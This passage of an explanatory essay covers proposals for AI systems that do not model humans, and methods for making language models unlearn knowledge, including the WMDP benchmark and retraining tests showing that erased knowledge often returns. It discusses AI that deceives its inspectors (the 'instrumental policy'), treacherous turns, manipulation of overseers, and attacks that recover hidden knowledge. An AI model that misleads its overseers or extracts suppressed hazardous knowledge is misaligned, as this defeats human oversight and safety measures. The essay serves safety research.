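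Two further arguments depend on the claim that predicting people well can involve simulating something like a person. The first is Yudkowsky's worry about mindcrime, a term Kumar and Garrabrant attribute to Bostrom. A good enough model of a human might share whatever makes humans morally important. The second is that unexpected agents could arise inside the system. People plan, so to predict what a person will do, a system may end up searching through possible planners for one that behaves the same way, and the one it finds may have its own goals. Kumar and Garrabrant think modelling humans makes this only slightly more likely.

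### What would such a system be good for?

Kumar and Garrabrant did not present their arguments as decisive. They wanted more engineering work on safe AI without human models because nearly all practical proposals at the time relied on human feedback. They thought this approach had plausibly been neglected because it is difficult. They also admitted that it is unclear how anyone would put such a system to good use. Even if it could prove theorems or assemble objects atom by atom, somebody would still have to use these abilities to bring about a better future, and giving a superhumanly capable tool to a few people, or to everyone, would not obviously achieve that.

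Every task also contains some information about people. It is hard to describe the task of designing public transport without describing passengers. Even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever set it, particularly if they chose it because it resembles a practical problem.

Specifying the task is another problem. People who write down an objective usually leave out things they care about, such as not flooding a village to build a reservoir. Many researchers therefore want the machine to work out what its users mean. Nobody knows how to automate that without a human model, so people would have to write every specification themselves or have it written by another system that also lacked a human model. A system with a human model may also perform better, because some of the abilities developers want to automate are human ones, and information about what people prefer may be inseparable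 from them.

Rohin Shah, a researcher who later worked at DeepMind, made a general argument from these difficulties in a comment on the post. If an AI could start with any of a huge number of possible goals, say 2ⁿ, then picking one takes n bits of information about what people want, because each bit halves the number of goals that remain. An instruction to avoid large side effects supplies only a few bits. The most useful systems will be those that acquire and correctly interpret the most bits, and a system with that much information about what people want already understands people well.

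The argument is weakest where people can state the whole task precisely. The rules of Go are enough to train a program that plays better than any person, and Shah himself later mentioned AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a scientific example. A proposal called STEM AI would extend the approach by training a system only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, while its developers inspect its workings to check that it models nothing else. Such a system might cure diseases, but it could not help with research on making AI safe for people, because its safety depends on having no model of them. It might also supply the technology for more powerful AI systems before anyone knew how to control them.

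Shah therefore thought the research was worthwhile only in unusual circumstances. Either a single developer would have to be so far ahead that it could build a less useful system without falling behind, or the whole world would have to agree not to build the more useful kind. Christiano made the same point in his remark about giving up usefulness. Developers have since trained their leading systems on as much human writing as they could get.

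### The price in oversight

Garrabrant and Shah discussed the question again in a recorded conversation in February 2021. Garrabrant said that developers might be able to build a highly capable system that does science without modelling people, that such a system might be much safer, and that its science might be enough to save the world. He suggested brain-scanning technology as an example of useful science. He was not certain of any of the three claims, and Shah was a little more pessimistic about each.

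Shah first argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, not on whether people supply its training feedback. A system can learn physics from human teachers without learning much about them, whereas one that sells things has to understand customers. Garrabrant answered that it depends on what the teachers judge. If they check only results, such as whether a predicted orbit is right, a program could do their job. But in the training schemes that safety researchers favoured, people also judge steps in the reasoning.

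Shah agreed and made the point more strongly. He argued that nobody has a standard of good reasoning that is independent of human judgement, so feedback on reasoning necessarily carries information about the humans who give it, and the system will pick that information up. He guessed that such feedback might increase the information about humans in a physics system tenfold, though he stressed that he had made up the number. In a sales or marketing system it would add perhaps 1 percent, because the task already contains so much information about humans.

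Shah thought the main argument against avoiding human models was that developers would have to give up human oversight of how a system thinks, which could greatly improve safety. A system that learns from results alone has to discover how to reason, as evolution did, and it might arrive at methods that nobody can follow. Garrabrant agreed that this was a real danger but thought it differed in kind from the danger of manipulation. He did not know which was greater and wanted researchers to study both. Shah thought that a plan based on oversight was at least a hundred times more likely to succeed.

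By then Garrabrant had also changed his main reason for avoiding human models. He worried less that a system might slip from modelling people into manipulating them, and more that its overseers could not tell the difference. He suggested that after twenty years of work, researchers might be able to look inside a system and see whether it is thinking about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of their seeing whether it is thinking about people in order to help them or to manipulate them. If the system should not be thinking about people at all, any sign that it is doing so is a warning. This version also answers the objection about the police program, because it concerns what an inspector can recognise rather than what a program might turn into.

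Shah was more hopeful about inspection. He mostly accepted that a system without knowledge of people could hardly carry out a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to act against its developers, if the system was only somewhat more capable than humans. But he expected this protection to weaken as systems improved. A far more capable system with goals of its own would seek resources, so it would learn about the world that contains them. It would discover people and might very quickly learn all it needed about them. Garrabrant did not want to rely forever on systems without models of people either.

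### Hiding people from the learner

Later in 2021, Christiano considered whether ignorance of people could make an AI more honest. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (Christiano, 2021) concerns an AI that is trained to answer questions using people's judgements of its answers. If the questions are about welds, the AI could learn to report what it knows about each weld, or it could learn to say whatever a human inspector would say, which Christiano calls the instrumental policy. Both methods get full marks whenever the inspector is right. But when the AI has detected a crack that the inspector cannot see, the instrumental policy gives the wrong answer and gets the better mark.

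Christiano feared that training would produce the instrumental policy because it is easier to learn. To answer honestly, the AI has to translate its own way of representing welds into human language. If it already has a model of how people answer questions, it can use that instead. He therefore asked whether developers could hide facts about people and the training process, so that predicting the inspector would be hard and answering honestly would be easier to learn.

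If the AI had no information about people, it would have no model of people to reuse. In practice, Christiano thought, some information would always leak through. Tools, buildings and other things people make are evidence of how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them. The AI could use this evidence to predict its judges, but the evidence might not help it answer honestly. Even a partial leak could therefore favour predicting the judges over answering honestly.

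The AI could also reach much the same result without already having a model of people. It might learn to convert its own detailed picture of the world into the simpler picture a person would have, and answer from that. Hiding information would not prevent this, because the AI could reconstruct the person's picture from the answers that developers reward during training.

Christiano objected more generally that the method amounts to what computer security experts call security through obscurity. Developers would be relying on a fixed set of facts staying hidden from a system that keeps getting better at working things out. He preferred methods that would still work if the AI had a good model of people and of its own training. He did not rule out returning to the idea if everything else failed, but wrote that he was "not nearly that desperate yet".

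The discussion under his post turned to systems that forget a fact no matter how often someone repeats it to them. One way to build such a system is to train it until a second program, the adversary, can no longer extract the fact from the system's internal calculations. This makes much more sense for a secret password, which the adversary can learn only from the system, than for facts about what people are like. An adversary that already has those facts can answer correctly without finding them in the system, and one with too little time or computing power to learn them may miss knowledge that the system has only disguised.

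### Systems that learn from human writing

Kumar and Garrabrant noted that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. Large language models are trained on human text. The risks that motivate avoiding models of people are real in these systems, but erasing knowledge after training is a much weaker remedy than never supplying it.

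The argument about audits is a matter of degree, so erasing what a model knows about its reviewers should make their approval somewhat better evidence. But ratings can train a habit, such as a confident tone, that keeps winning approval after that knowledge is gone, just as the habit of slowing down near yellow vests would persist. Only a system that had never been trained on approval would give the reviewers the independence that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted.

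Manipulation depends mostly on general psychology, which a model would still know after forgetting a few engineers. Removing a model's knowledge of its makers would also do little to address the arguments about simulated people and unexpected agents, because a model that can write convincing dialogue for thousands of characters has to represent people in some way. Erasure would not have prevented the OpenAI accident either, because the model learned what people disliked from the reward, which kept supplying that information throughout training.

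Garrabrant's argument about inspection fails for a general assistant, which has innocent reasons to think about people in almost every task. It may work better for a narrow subject. A welding robot seldom needs to think about who made it, so if inspectors could recognise such thoughts in its network, they could treat them as a warning. The operators would then need a reliable way to detect these thoughts more than a way to erase the knowledge behind them.

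Shah's dilemma still applies if people oversee the system's reasoning while it learns and erase its knowledge of people after training. Removing everything that came from the overseers would also undo what they had taught it, as with the makers' training examples, while leaving it in would keep some information about people in the system.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* discusses the opposite worry, that AI systems built by current methods will have motives too alien to be safe. If so, removing human content could make them even more alien. Kumar and Garrabrant advised developers to decide early whether to use human models, and then to model people either very well or not at all. A language model that has lost part of its knowledge of people does neither, and it may still understand people well enough to mislead them while understanding less of what they want.

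## How do unlearning methods try to erase knowledge from a trained network?

To make a trained language model lose what it knows about its makers, developers have to change its weights. Nobody can inspect the weights and tell which ones hold that knowledge, so most methods find the changes through further training. Developers specify how the changed model should treat the forget set and the retain set, and the training adjusts the weights to approximate that behavior.

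### Retraining all or part of the model

The surest method is to retrain the model without the forget set, which automatically satisfies the exact definition of unlearning. But few deletion requests justify the cost. *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich's account of their 2023 experiment at Microsoft, puts it at tens of millions of dollars or more for a very large model.

Developers can reduce the computation needed for unlearning if they prepare for deletion before training. In SISA, a scheme Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, developers divide the data into shards and train a separate model on each. The finished system combines their predictions, for instance by a vote. To forget an example, the developers retrain only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 equal shards, this takes a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain everything. They can reduce the computation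 further by giving each model its shard in slices and storing a copy of the weights after each slice. Retraining can then resume from the last copy saved before the unwanted example was introduced.

Sharding suits a customer who wants one record deleted, but it does little for a subject that many documents mention. If k documents fall at random among S shards, the expected number of shards with at least one of them is

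S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^k).

With 20 shards, ten documents about the makers affect about 8 shards on average. A hundred documents affect nearly all 20, so the developers have to retrain almost the whole system.

Lizzo and Heck report that SISA gave significant speedups for image classification and tabular data, but they consider such schemes rarely practical for large language models. These schemes need much more storage and a special training procedure from the start, and sharding can make a language model less fair. Each model also learns from only a fraction of the text, and language models owe much of their ability to the amount of text they train on.

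Other early methods estimated how far an example had moved the weights and then moved them back, in some cases with a mathematical guarantee. These methods need the Hessian, a table that records how each pair of weights jointly affects the model's error. A model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, so nobody can compute it in full.

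### Gradient ascent

Most current methods therefore start from the finished model and train it a little further. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to August 2026, give a general formula for the quantity that this training tries to make as small as possible:

J = λ_f · L_forget + λ_r · L_retain + γ · Ω.

L_forget is low when the model has lost the target knowledge, and L_retain is low when it still does well on the retain set. Ω measures how far the model has moved from the original, and some methods leave it out. Developers weight the terms by choosing the three multipliers. Much of the difference between methods is in how they define L_forget.

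The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. If a model gives the correct next word a probability p, its loss on that word is −ln p. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower this loss, while gradient ascent adjusts them to raise it on the examples in the forget set. This is meant to roughly undo what the original training did with those examples.

Suppose the forget set contains the sentence "The engineer who designed the arm is Okafor", and the model gives the last word a probability of 0.8. The loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. Gradient ascent might lower the probability to 0.01, which raises the loss to 4.6. The model has now practically stopped naming Okafor, but training can keep raising the loss because it has no upper limit. At a probability of one in a million, the loss is 13.8.

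The updates also get stronger as gradient ascent continues. A language model gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. An update pushes on the correct word's score with a force proportional to 1 − p, where p is that word's probability. In ordinary training, p rises towards 1, so the force shrinks as the model learns. In gradient ascent, p falls, so the force grows, from 0.2 at the start of the Okafor example to 0.99 at the end. The method therefore pushes hardest on words that the model has already stopped predicting. These updates also change weights that the model uses for everything else.

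Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, called the result catastrophic collapse. They used a benchmark called TOFU, which consists of profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors are invented, no model can have learned about them in pretraining. The researchers trained Llama 2, a language model from Meta, on all the profiles and then tried to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of them. They were also able to train a model on only the remaining profiles, which gave them the standard that the exact definition requires.

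A statistical test measured forgetting by checking whether the unlearned model's responses to the forgotten questions differed from the retrained model's. The test gives a number between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.05 counted as meaningful forgetting. In the 1 percent task, gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model after six updates, then rapidly moved away. Further updates drove the model's general usefulness to zero and reduced its answers to gibberish. Gibberish is also a failure of forgetting, because a model that had never read about an author would give a fluent wrong answer.

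Developers usually add a retain term to prevent such damage. It may be the ordinary loss on the retain set, or a penalty for predictions on that set that differ from the original model's. Either one discourages changes to other knowledge, but neither limits the forget term. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, models trained with gradient ascent and a retain loss still collapsed. Stopping early can avoid this, but they found no pattern in when to stop.

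### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues' remedy adapts a method that developers use to teach models which answers people prefer. In direct preference optimisation, the training data consist of pairs of answers to the same question, and the model learns to make the better answer more probable and the worse one less so, relative to the original model. An item in a forget set resembles the worse half of such a pair. Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, leaves out the better half and keeps the rest of the formula:

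L_NPO = (2/β) · ln(1 + (p / p_ref)^β), averaged over the forget set.

Here p_ref is the probability that the original model gave the text, and β is a positive number that the developers choose. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this one cannot fall below 0. As p approaches 0, so does the fraction, and the loss approaches (2/β) · ln 1 = 0.

The effect on training is easiest to see in the size of the updates. An NPO update points in the same direction as a gradient ascent update on the same example, but it has an extra weight:

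w = 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β).

With β = 1, the weight is 2p / (p + p_ref). In the Okafor example p_ref is 0.8, so the weight starts at 1.6 / 1.6 = 1, and NPO begins the same way as gradient ascent. Once the probability has fallen to 0.01, the weight is 0.02 / 0.81, or about 0.025. An NPO update is then only about a fortieth as strong as a gradient ascent update, so training concentrates on sentences to which the model still assigns high probability. With a smaller β, the weight falls more slowly as the probability drops. With β = 0.1, it is still 0.78 at a probability of 0.01, and as β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

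Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier and under conditions that include little overlap between the forgotten examples, the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of updates under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. The proof doesn't cover language models, but their experiments fit it. When the task was to forget 5 percent of the authors, only versions of NPO passed the 0.05 mark. At 10 percent, only NPO with a retain loss passed it while preserving most of the model's usefulness. With a heavier retain term, this combination also forgot 90 percent of the authors.

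To the researchers' surprise, the retain loss also improved the forgetting itself, up to a point. As they raised its weight from 0 to 2, the unlearned model came closer to the retrained one, but between 2 and 5 it moved away again. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the particular facts, so the model writes a normal sentence with the wrong name in it. A robot treated this way might confidently name the wrong builder instead of saying it doesn't know who built it.

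TOFU is a favourable test for all these methods. The model learned about the fictitious authors from 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in a short final stage of training, and the forget set is drawn from those same pairs. But a model learns about a real company during pretraining, from many kinds of text that mention the company and that nobody has listed.

### Disrupting the network's internal signals

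Knowledge of a whole field, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, is even harder to list. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted a method that would remove such knowledge after training on only a sample of texts from the field. Their method interferes with the network's processing before it produces a word, rather than making particular words less probable.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, called its activations, which the next layer takes as input. Unlike the model's weights, activations change with the text. Later layers use the activations from earlier ones to identify what a passage is about and predict how it should continue.

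Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, makes these activations useless when the text is hazardous. The developers choose one fairly early layer and a random direction u, which they keep fixed throughout, and multiply it by a large number c. Training then minimises two terms. Write h(t) for the activations of token t in the model under training, and h₀(t) for those in a frozen copy of the original:

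L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over tokens in the forget texts

L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over tokens in the retain texts

L = L_forget + α · L_retain.

The double bars stand for the distance between two lists of numbers, and α sets the importance of the retain term. Suppose a token has two activations, 1 and −2, and c·u is (6, 8). If the token comes from a forget text, its loss is 5² + 10² = 125, and training moves the activations towards (6, 8). If it comes from a retain text, the target is the original activations. A drift from 1 to 1.1 in the first number adds only 0.01 to the loss before weighting, but Li and colleagues set α at 1,200 for one model, which raises this to 12. Training therefore pushes activations far from their original values on forget texts while barely changing them on retain texts.

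The layers that RMU changes must still distinguish hazardous text from ordinary text, so the model may still be able to recognise a subject it can no longer discuss, much as a filter for Spiderman has to contain information about Spiderman.

An earlier version of the method, called CUT, pushed activations in a direction meant to resemble those of a novice in the subject. When Li and colleagues tested which elements of the method mattered, they found that it worked because the activations became larger, whatever their direction. A random direction performed as well as the novice one. They attributed this to later layers having difficulty processing such large activations. The method is also efficient because it only needs to change weights in the chosen layer and the two before it. Li and colleagues acknowledged that changing three layers may obscure knowledge more than unlearn it, and they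 found that further training on the forget texts brought the knowledge back.

### The WMDP study

To test RMU, Li and colleagues needed a measure of dangerous knowledge that they could publish without spreading it. Experts in biology, computer security and chemistry first worked out how someone might carry out an attack, then wrote multiple-choice questions about knowledge that leads up to, is close to or is part of the dangerous knowledge. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the set cost over $200,000 to develop. Time reported that the first release, in March 2024, had 4,157 questions. The later edition has 3,668, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry.

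The unlearning used collections of text, not the questions. For biology, the forget texts were scientific papers, including those the experts had used to write the questions. For computer security, the researchers searched the code-sharing site GitHub for phrases such as "firewall bypass", then had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive content and kept those that scored at least 9. They had also collected harmless texts on biology and computing for the retain set, but RMU worked better with general articles from Wikipedia. Retain texts too similar to the forget texts tended to reteach the model what it was supposed to forget.

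The table gives scores for three openly available models before and after RMU was applied. Guessing would score 25 percent on the questions with four options. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general academic knowledge, and MT-Bench is a conversation test graded by GPT-4.

| Model | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP computer security (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
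| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

The models lost most of their advantage over guessing on both hazardous subjects. Their overall MMLU scores fell by at most 2 points, but their scores in neighbouring subjects such as virology fell much more. The researchers did not try to remove knowledge of chemistry because, according to Time, they judged that dangerous chemistry is more closely tied to ordinary chemistry and could do less damage.

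Three existing methods did worse on Zephyr. LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with other terms, lowered the biology score only to 59.5 percent, while the MT-Bench score collapsed to 1.00. Selective synaptic dampening shrinks the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. It lowered the biology score to 50.2 percent, but the MMLU score also fell by 17 points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to this method and to the third, SCRUB, because both were designed for image classifiers and Li and colleagues had to adapt them.

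The forget texts for biology overlapped with the sources of the questions, so the low scores might mean that the model lost the content of particular papers rather than knowledge of the field. Li and colleagues could partly check this with 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the published questions, both before and after unlearning. This suggests that the effect went beyond the published questions, although the withheld ones came from the same project and cover similar topics.

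RMU would appeal to the robot's operators because they might need only a good sample of the documents about the makers, rather than every one. But texts about a company's engineers look much like texts about any other engineers, whereas texts about dangerous biology share a distinctive vocabulary that a network can recognise at an early layer. It may therefore be hard to disrupt the network's activations for the company's engineers without also disrupting those for other engineers.

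Later work tries to be more selective. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU pushes activations without considering which features of a text they represent, even though harmful and harmless knowledge overlap in the activations. It proposes a version that takes those features into account. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) argues that nobody can interpret the changes RMU makes to the weights, and that the training takes a lot of computation. It instead uses a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that translates activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to recognisable subjects, so developers can hold the features for an unwanted subject at a fixed value while the model runs.

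### Giving the model something else to predict

A model whose activations have been disrupted may produce nonsense. When Li and colleagues used an automated attack to make the unlearned Yi-34B answer a dangerous question, it produced gibberish. That may be acceptable in a chatbot that someone is trying to misuse, but an agent in the middle of a task needs to keep working. Developers can instead train the model on what to write in place of the forgotten material.

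The crudest way to replace a model's answers is to train it to respond "I don't know" to each question in the forget set. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, models trained this way also claimed not to know the answers to commonsense questions.

Eldan and Russinovich looked for more natural replacements when they tried to make a version of Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books. Given "When Harry went back to school that fall", the original model would continue with a detailed story set in J. K. Rowling's world. A model that had never read the books would presumably write about an ordinary schoolboy. Eldan and Russinovich needed to find out what such a model would have predicted for every word of the books.

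Eldan and Russinovich combined two ways of estimating what a model would predict if it had never been trained on the Harry Potter books. They first trained a copy of the model further on the books, which made it even more inclined to write about wizards, and compared its predictions with the original's. If a word had become clearly more likely, it probably came from the books, so the model should avoid it. They also replaced expressions unique to the books with generic ones and had the model predict how the altered text would continue. Without those expressions to prompt it, the model made predictions like those it might have made with no knowledge of Harry Potter.

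This gave them an alternative to each word that the model was supposed to forget. They then trained the original model on the real text of the books, but with the alternatives as the correct answers. During training, the model became gradually less likely to continue "Harry Potter studies" with "magic", and more likely to continue it with "law" or "at". Its results on general benchmarks stayed about the same. It did invent answers to questions about the books, which Eldan and Russinovich attributed to Llama 2's existing tendency to make things up about unfamiliar names. They also published the model and invited others to try to recover the knowledge.

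The method needs a generic equivalent for each specific thing it removes. An equivalent for Harry Potter is easy to find, such as a boy called Harry who goes to an ordinary school. For a robot's makers, developers could substitute an invented company and invented engineers, but the robot would then believe in makers who don't exist. To leave it with no idea that anyone made it, they would need to know how a machine without that idea would continue a sentence about its own design, and ordinary text contains no examples of this.

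A second model can also supply the replacement predictions. In knowledge distillation, the unlearned model is a student trained to imitate a teacher that either never saw the forget set or was trained to suppress it. Lizzo and Heck describe a version in which the student learns to treat the forget set as the teacher treats unrelated text it hasn't seen before. Distillation works with many kinds of network, but it requires training the teacher and finding suitable extra data, which takes a lot of resources for large models.

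*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) introduces Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which gets the replacement predictions from the model's own estimate of what belongs to a concept. A language model assigns probabilities to words in any context, and Bayes' rule converts these into a probability that a word belongs to a subject. Suppose a model assigns the word "capsid", the shell of a virus, a probability of 0.04 in virology texts and 0.01 in other texts. If both kinds of text were equally common, seeing the word would imply a 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 80 percent chance that the text was about virology.

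ELM uses judgements of this kind to define new predictions that make material the model associates with the concept less likely, then trains the model to match them. Unlike gradient ascent, this training has a definite target and so a natural stopping point. Gandikota and colleagues tested ELM on biological security, computer security and a literary subject. They report that the trained models scored close to chance on the erased concepts, still wrote coherently, performed as before on unrelated benchmarks and strongly resisted attempts to extract the knowledge.

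ELM confines its changes to low-rank updates. Many of the weights in a language model form large square or rectangular tables, and a low-rank update changes a table W by adding the product of two much thinner ones:

W_new = W + B·A.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the update has only 65,536 numbers to train. This reduces the compute needed for training and limits how much the model can change.

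A method that uses the model's own concepts could help with a request such as "forget the people who built you", for which nobody can write a complete forget set. But it can only be as good as those concepts. The model might not classify a sentence about how a certain team tests its software as being about its makers, even if it could infer a lot about them by combining that sentence with other information.

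### Subtracting knowledge

Some methods treat knowledge as a quantity that developers can measure and take away. To make a task vector, they train a copy of the model further on the unwanted material and record how far each weight moves:

τ = θ_after − θ_before,

where θ stands for all the weights together. They then subtract a multiple of τ from the original model. If a weight rose from 0.50 to 0.53 during the extra training, subtraction lowers it to 0.47. As with gradient ascent, the idea is that if moving one way strengthens the knowledge, moving the other way weakens it. Lizzo and Heck note that researchers have used task vectors to reduce toxic and biased writing, which are propensities and not items of knowledge.

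Subtraction removes too much when the unwanted material shares weights with something useful. Lizzo and Heck's own method, UNLEARN, first identifies the directions in the space of weights that a task uses, then removes from them whatever the forget task has in common with the tasks to be kept. For a forget direction v and a retain direction r, the part that remains is

v′ = v − ((v·r) / (r·r)) · r.

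If v is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), then v′ is (0, 4). The developers subtract only along v′, which leaves everything along r unchanged. If v and r point in almost the same direction, v′ is close to zero and little is left to subtract. That could happen if the makers' lessons and the skills they taught lie in nearly the same directions.

Developers can also change a model's predictions without changing its weights. In a method called unlearning from logit difference, they train a smaller assistant model to remember the forget set and forget everything else. Before the main model chooses a word, the system subtracts the assistant's scores from the main model's. Suppose the main model gives "Okafor" a score of 5 and "someone" a score of 3, while the assistant gives them 4 and 1. The differences are 1 and 2, so the system writes "someone". Lizzo and Heck report that methods of this type make models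 forget well with little loss of other knowledge. The methods are also easy to reverse, but developers have to run more than one model at a time.

This last method only suppresses the knowledge, since anyone who runs the main model without the assistant gets Okafor's name back.

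## Is the knowledge gone after unlearning, or only hidden?

Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU each produce a single changed model, so there is no assistant to switch off. If that model fails to name Okafor, it may have lost the name or learned to withhold it. Asking more questions can't settle which, because the model may still answer correctly when a question is worded in a way the testers didn't try. Eldan and Russinovich invited others to recover what their Harry Potter model had forgotten. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, report that Lynch and colleagues did so in several ways, including by changing the format of the questions.

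Looking inside the network is not conclusive either. Probes, which are small programs trained to read an answer from a model's activations, find little of the erased knowledge in models treated with RMU, yet people have got such models to produce it. Other researchers retrained unlearned models on the forgotten material and measured how quickly it returned. A quick return suggests that the knowledge was there all along, but retraining also teaches the model the material again, and there was no reliable standard for when a return was too quick to be new learning.

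### Retraining on some of the forgotten facts

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose that the correct year had been 1949 instead. If unlearning removes the fact, the weights should come out the same in both cases, apart from the chance variation in any training run. In other words, the unlearned weights and the correct answer should share no mutual information:

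I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where θ stands for the trained weights, U for the unlearning procedure and Y for the correct answer. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. Anyone who knows what the organisation is can rule out the Middle Ages, but not 1949.

Deeb and Roger test for removal indirectly, because training a second model on a world with different facts would be impractical. They collect facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain and the year Pac-Man was released. They apply an unlearning method to all of them, then retrain the model on one part, T, and test it on the other part, V. The facts in T can't teach the model those in V, so any accuracy on V above chance must come from information still in the weights. Retraining can bring this information out because unlearning may have taught the model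 a general tendency to withhold all these facts, which retraining on T then weakens for V as well.

Suppose a model answers 80 percent of four-choice questions correctly before unlearning and 25 percent afterwards, the same as guessing. If retraining on T raises its accuracy on V to 70 percent, most of the knowledge stayed in the weights. If accuracy stays near 25 percent, the method either removed the knowledge or hid it in a way this retraining can't reverse.

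Deeb and Roger summarise the outcome as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining.

In the invented example, if the original model still scores 80 percent after retraining, the rate is 70/80, or about 88 percent. A model that had lost all the tested knowledge would still guess a quarter of the answers correctly, so the scale starts at 25/80, or about 31 percent, rather than at zero.

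### Almost everything from pretraining came back

Most of the experiments used a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The model had learned three of the four sets of facts in pretraining. The first was major events of the twentieth century and their years. The second was MMLU, the test of general academic knowledge, with its subjects sorted into ten categories that have little in common. The third was a reduced version of WMDP. Deeb and Roger removed questions that tested a skill or resembled another question, which left 785 of the 3,260 questions on biology and computer security. For the fourth, they invented names, gave each a random year of birth, and taught these to the model by fine-tuning.

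Each set was divided into five parts of 157 questions. The model was retrained on four parts and tested on the fifth, and this was repeated with a different test part. The unlearning used plain statements of the facts, but the retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. To succeed, a method therefore had to remove the facts, not just the model's ability to answer one form of question.

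The researchers tested RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on statements that contain wrong answers. They adjusted the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retained material fell by no more than 5 percent. RMU and gradient ascent greatly reduced accuracy on the forgotten facts, while training on wrong answers reduced it less. After retraining, every recovery rate for the three sets of facts from pretraining was at least 88 percent. With this number of questions, the margin of error for each accuracy figure is at most about 5.5 percentage points, far too small to explain the result.

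To test whether the retain term had protected the model's knowledge of the years, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25 percent. The model still recovered most of that knowledge after retraining. They also retrained the Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had published after applying RMU. It regained most of its lost accuracy on the reduced WMDP questions, so unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

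### The invented birthdays

In the first version of the paper, Deeb and Roger reported that the birthdays could be recovered too. A reviewer for ICLR, a machine learning conference, then asked about duplicate names, and they found that a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. When they replaced the duplicates and reran the experiment, the recovery rate was below 35 percent for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers, not much more than guessing would give, but it remained high for RMU.

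A control experiment supports the corrected result. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never learned any of the birthdays, trained it on T and tested it on V. Its accuracy was at most 31.2 percent, so knowing some of the birthdays barely helps a model guess the others. Two of the three methods therefore seem to have removed most of the information from the weights.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes to a network, which later training can easily reverse. Alternatively, the model may have memorised each random birthday in isolation, and isolated facts may be easier to remove. Roger considered this plausible but pointed out that the exact year of a historical event is also fairly isolated. If isolation were the reason, the years should have come back less readily than the WMDP and MMLU facts, but they did not. Researchers could distinguish between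 the two explanations by scattering invented facts throughout a model's pretraining.

The correction matters for benchmarks such as TOFU, which test whether a method can remove facts about fictitious authors that a model learned in a short final stage of training. Such a benchmark may make a method look more effective than it would be on a fact that appears on many web pages. NPO's success on TOFU is therefore weak evidence that it could remove a model's knowledge of a real company. Deeb and Roger recommend testing on knowledge from pretraining, though they found this overestimate with only one set of invented facts.

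A robot may learn about its makers in both pretraining and post-training. If developers teach it the company's name during post-training, they may be able to remove that knowledge. What it learned in pretraining from news reports, staff pages and public code would be much harder to remove.

### Does a quick return only show that the gap was easy to fill?

One critic of the retraining test suggested that even if everything about Harry Potter could be cut out of a network perfectly, this might leave a Harry Potter-shaped hole that a little retraining on the subject would fill. The quick recovery would then be mistaken for evidence of hidden knowledge.

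Roger doubted that this made the test too strict. He replied that if a little training can recover the knowledge from the gap, developers can't be confident that somebody who wants to misuse the model won't extract it, or that a model with harmful aims won't notice the gap and work out the answers. He imagined replacing every fact in the books with its opposite. Anyone who noticed the pattern could recover the originals by reversing each statement.

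Using independent facts also weakens the objection, because retraining a model on other dates doesn't teach it that Pac-Man came out in 1980. If the retrained model answers 1980 rather than 1978, something in its weights must still favour the correct year. The objection is stronger against tests that retrain a model on the same subject as the questions, since the retraining may supply part of the answer.

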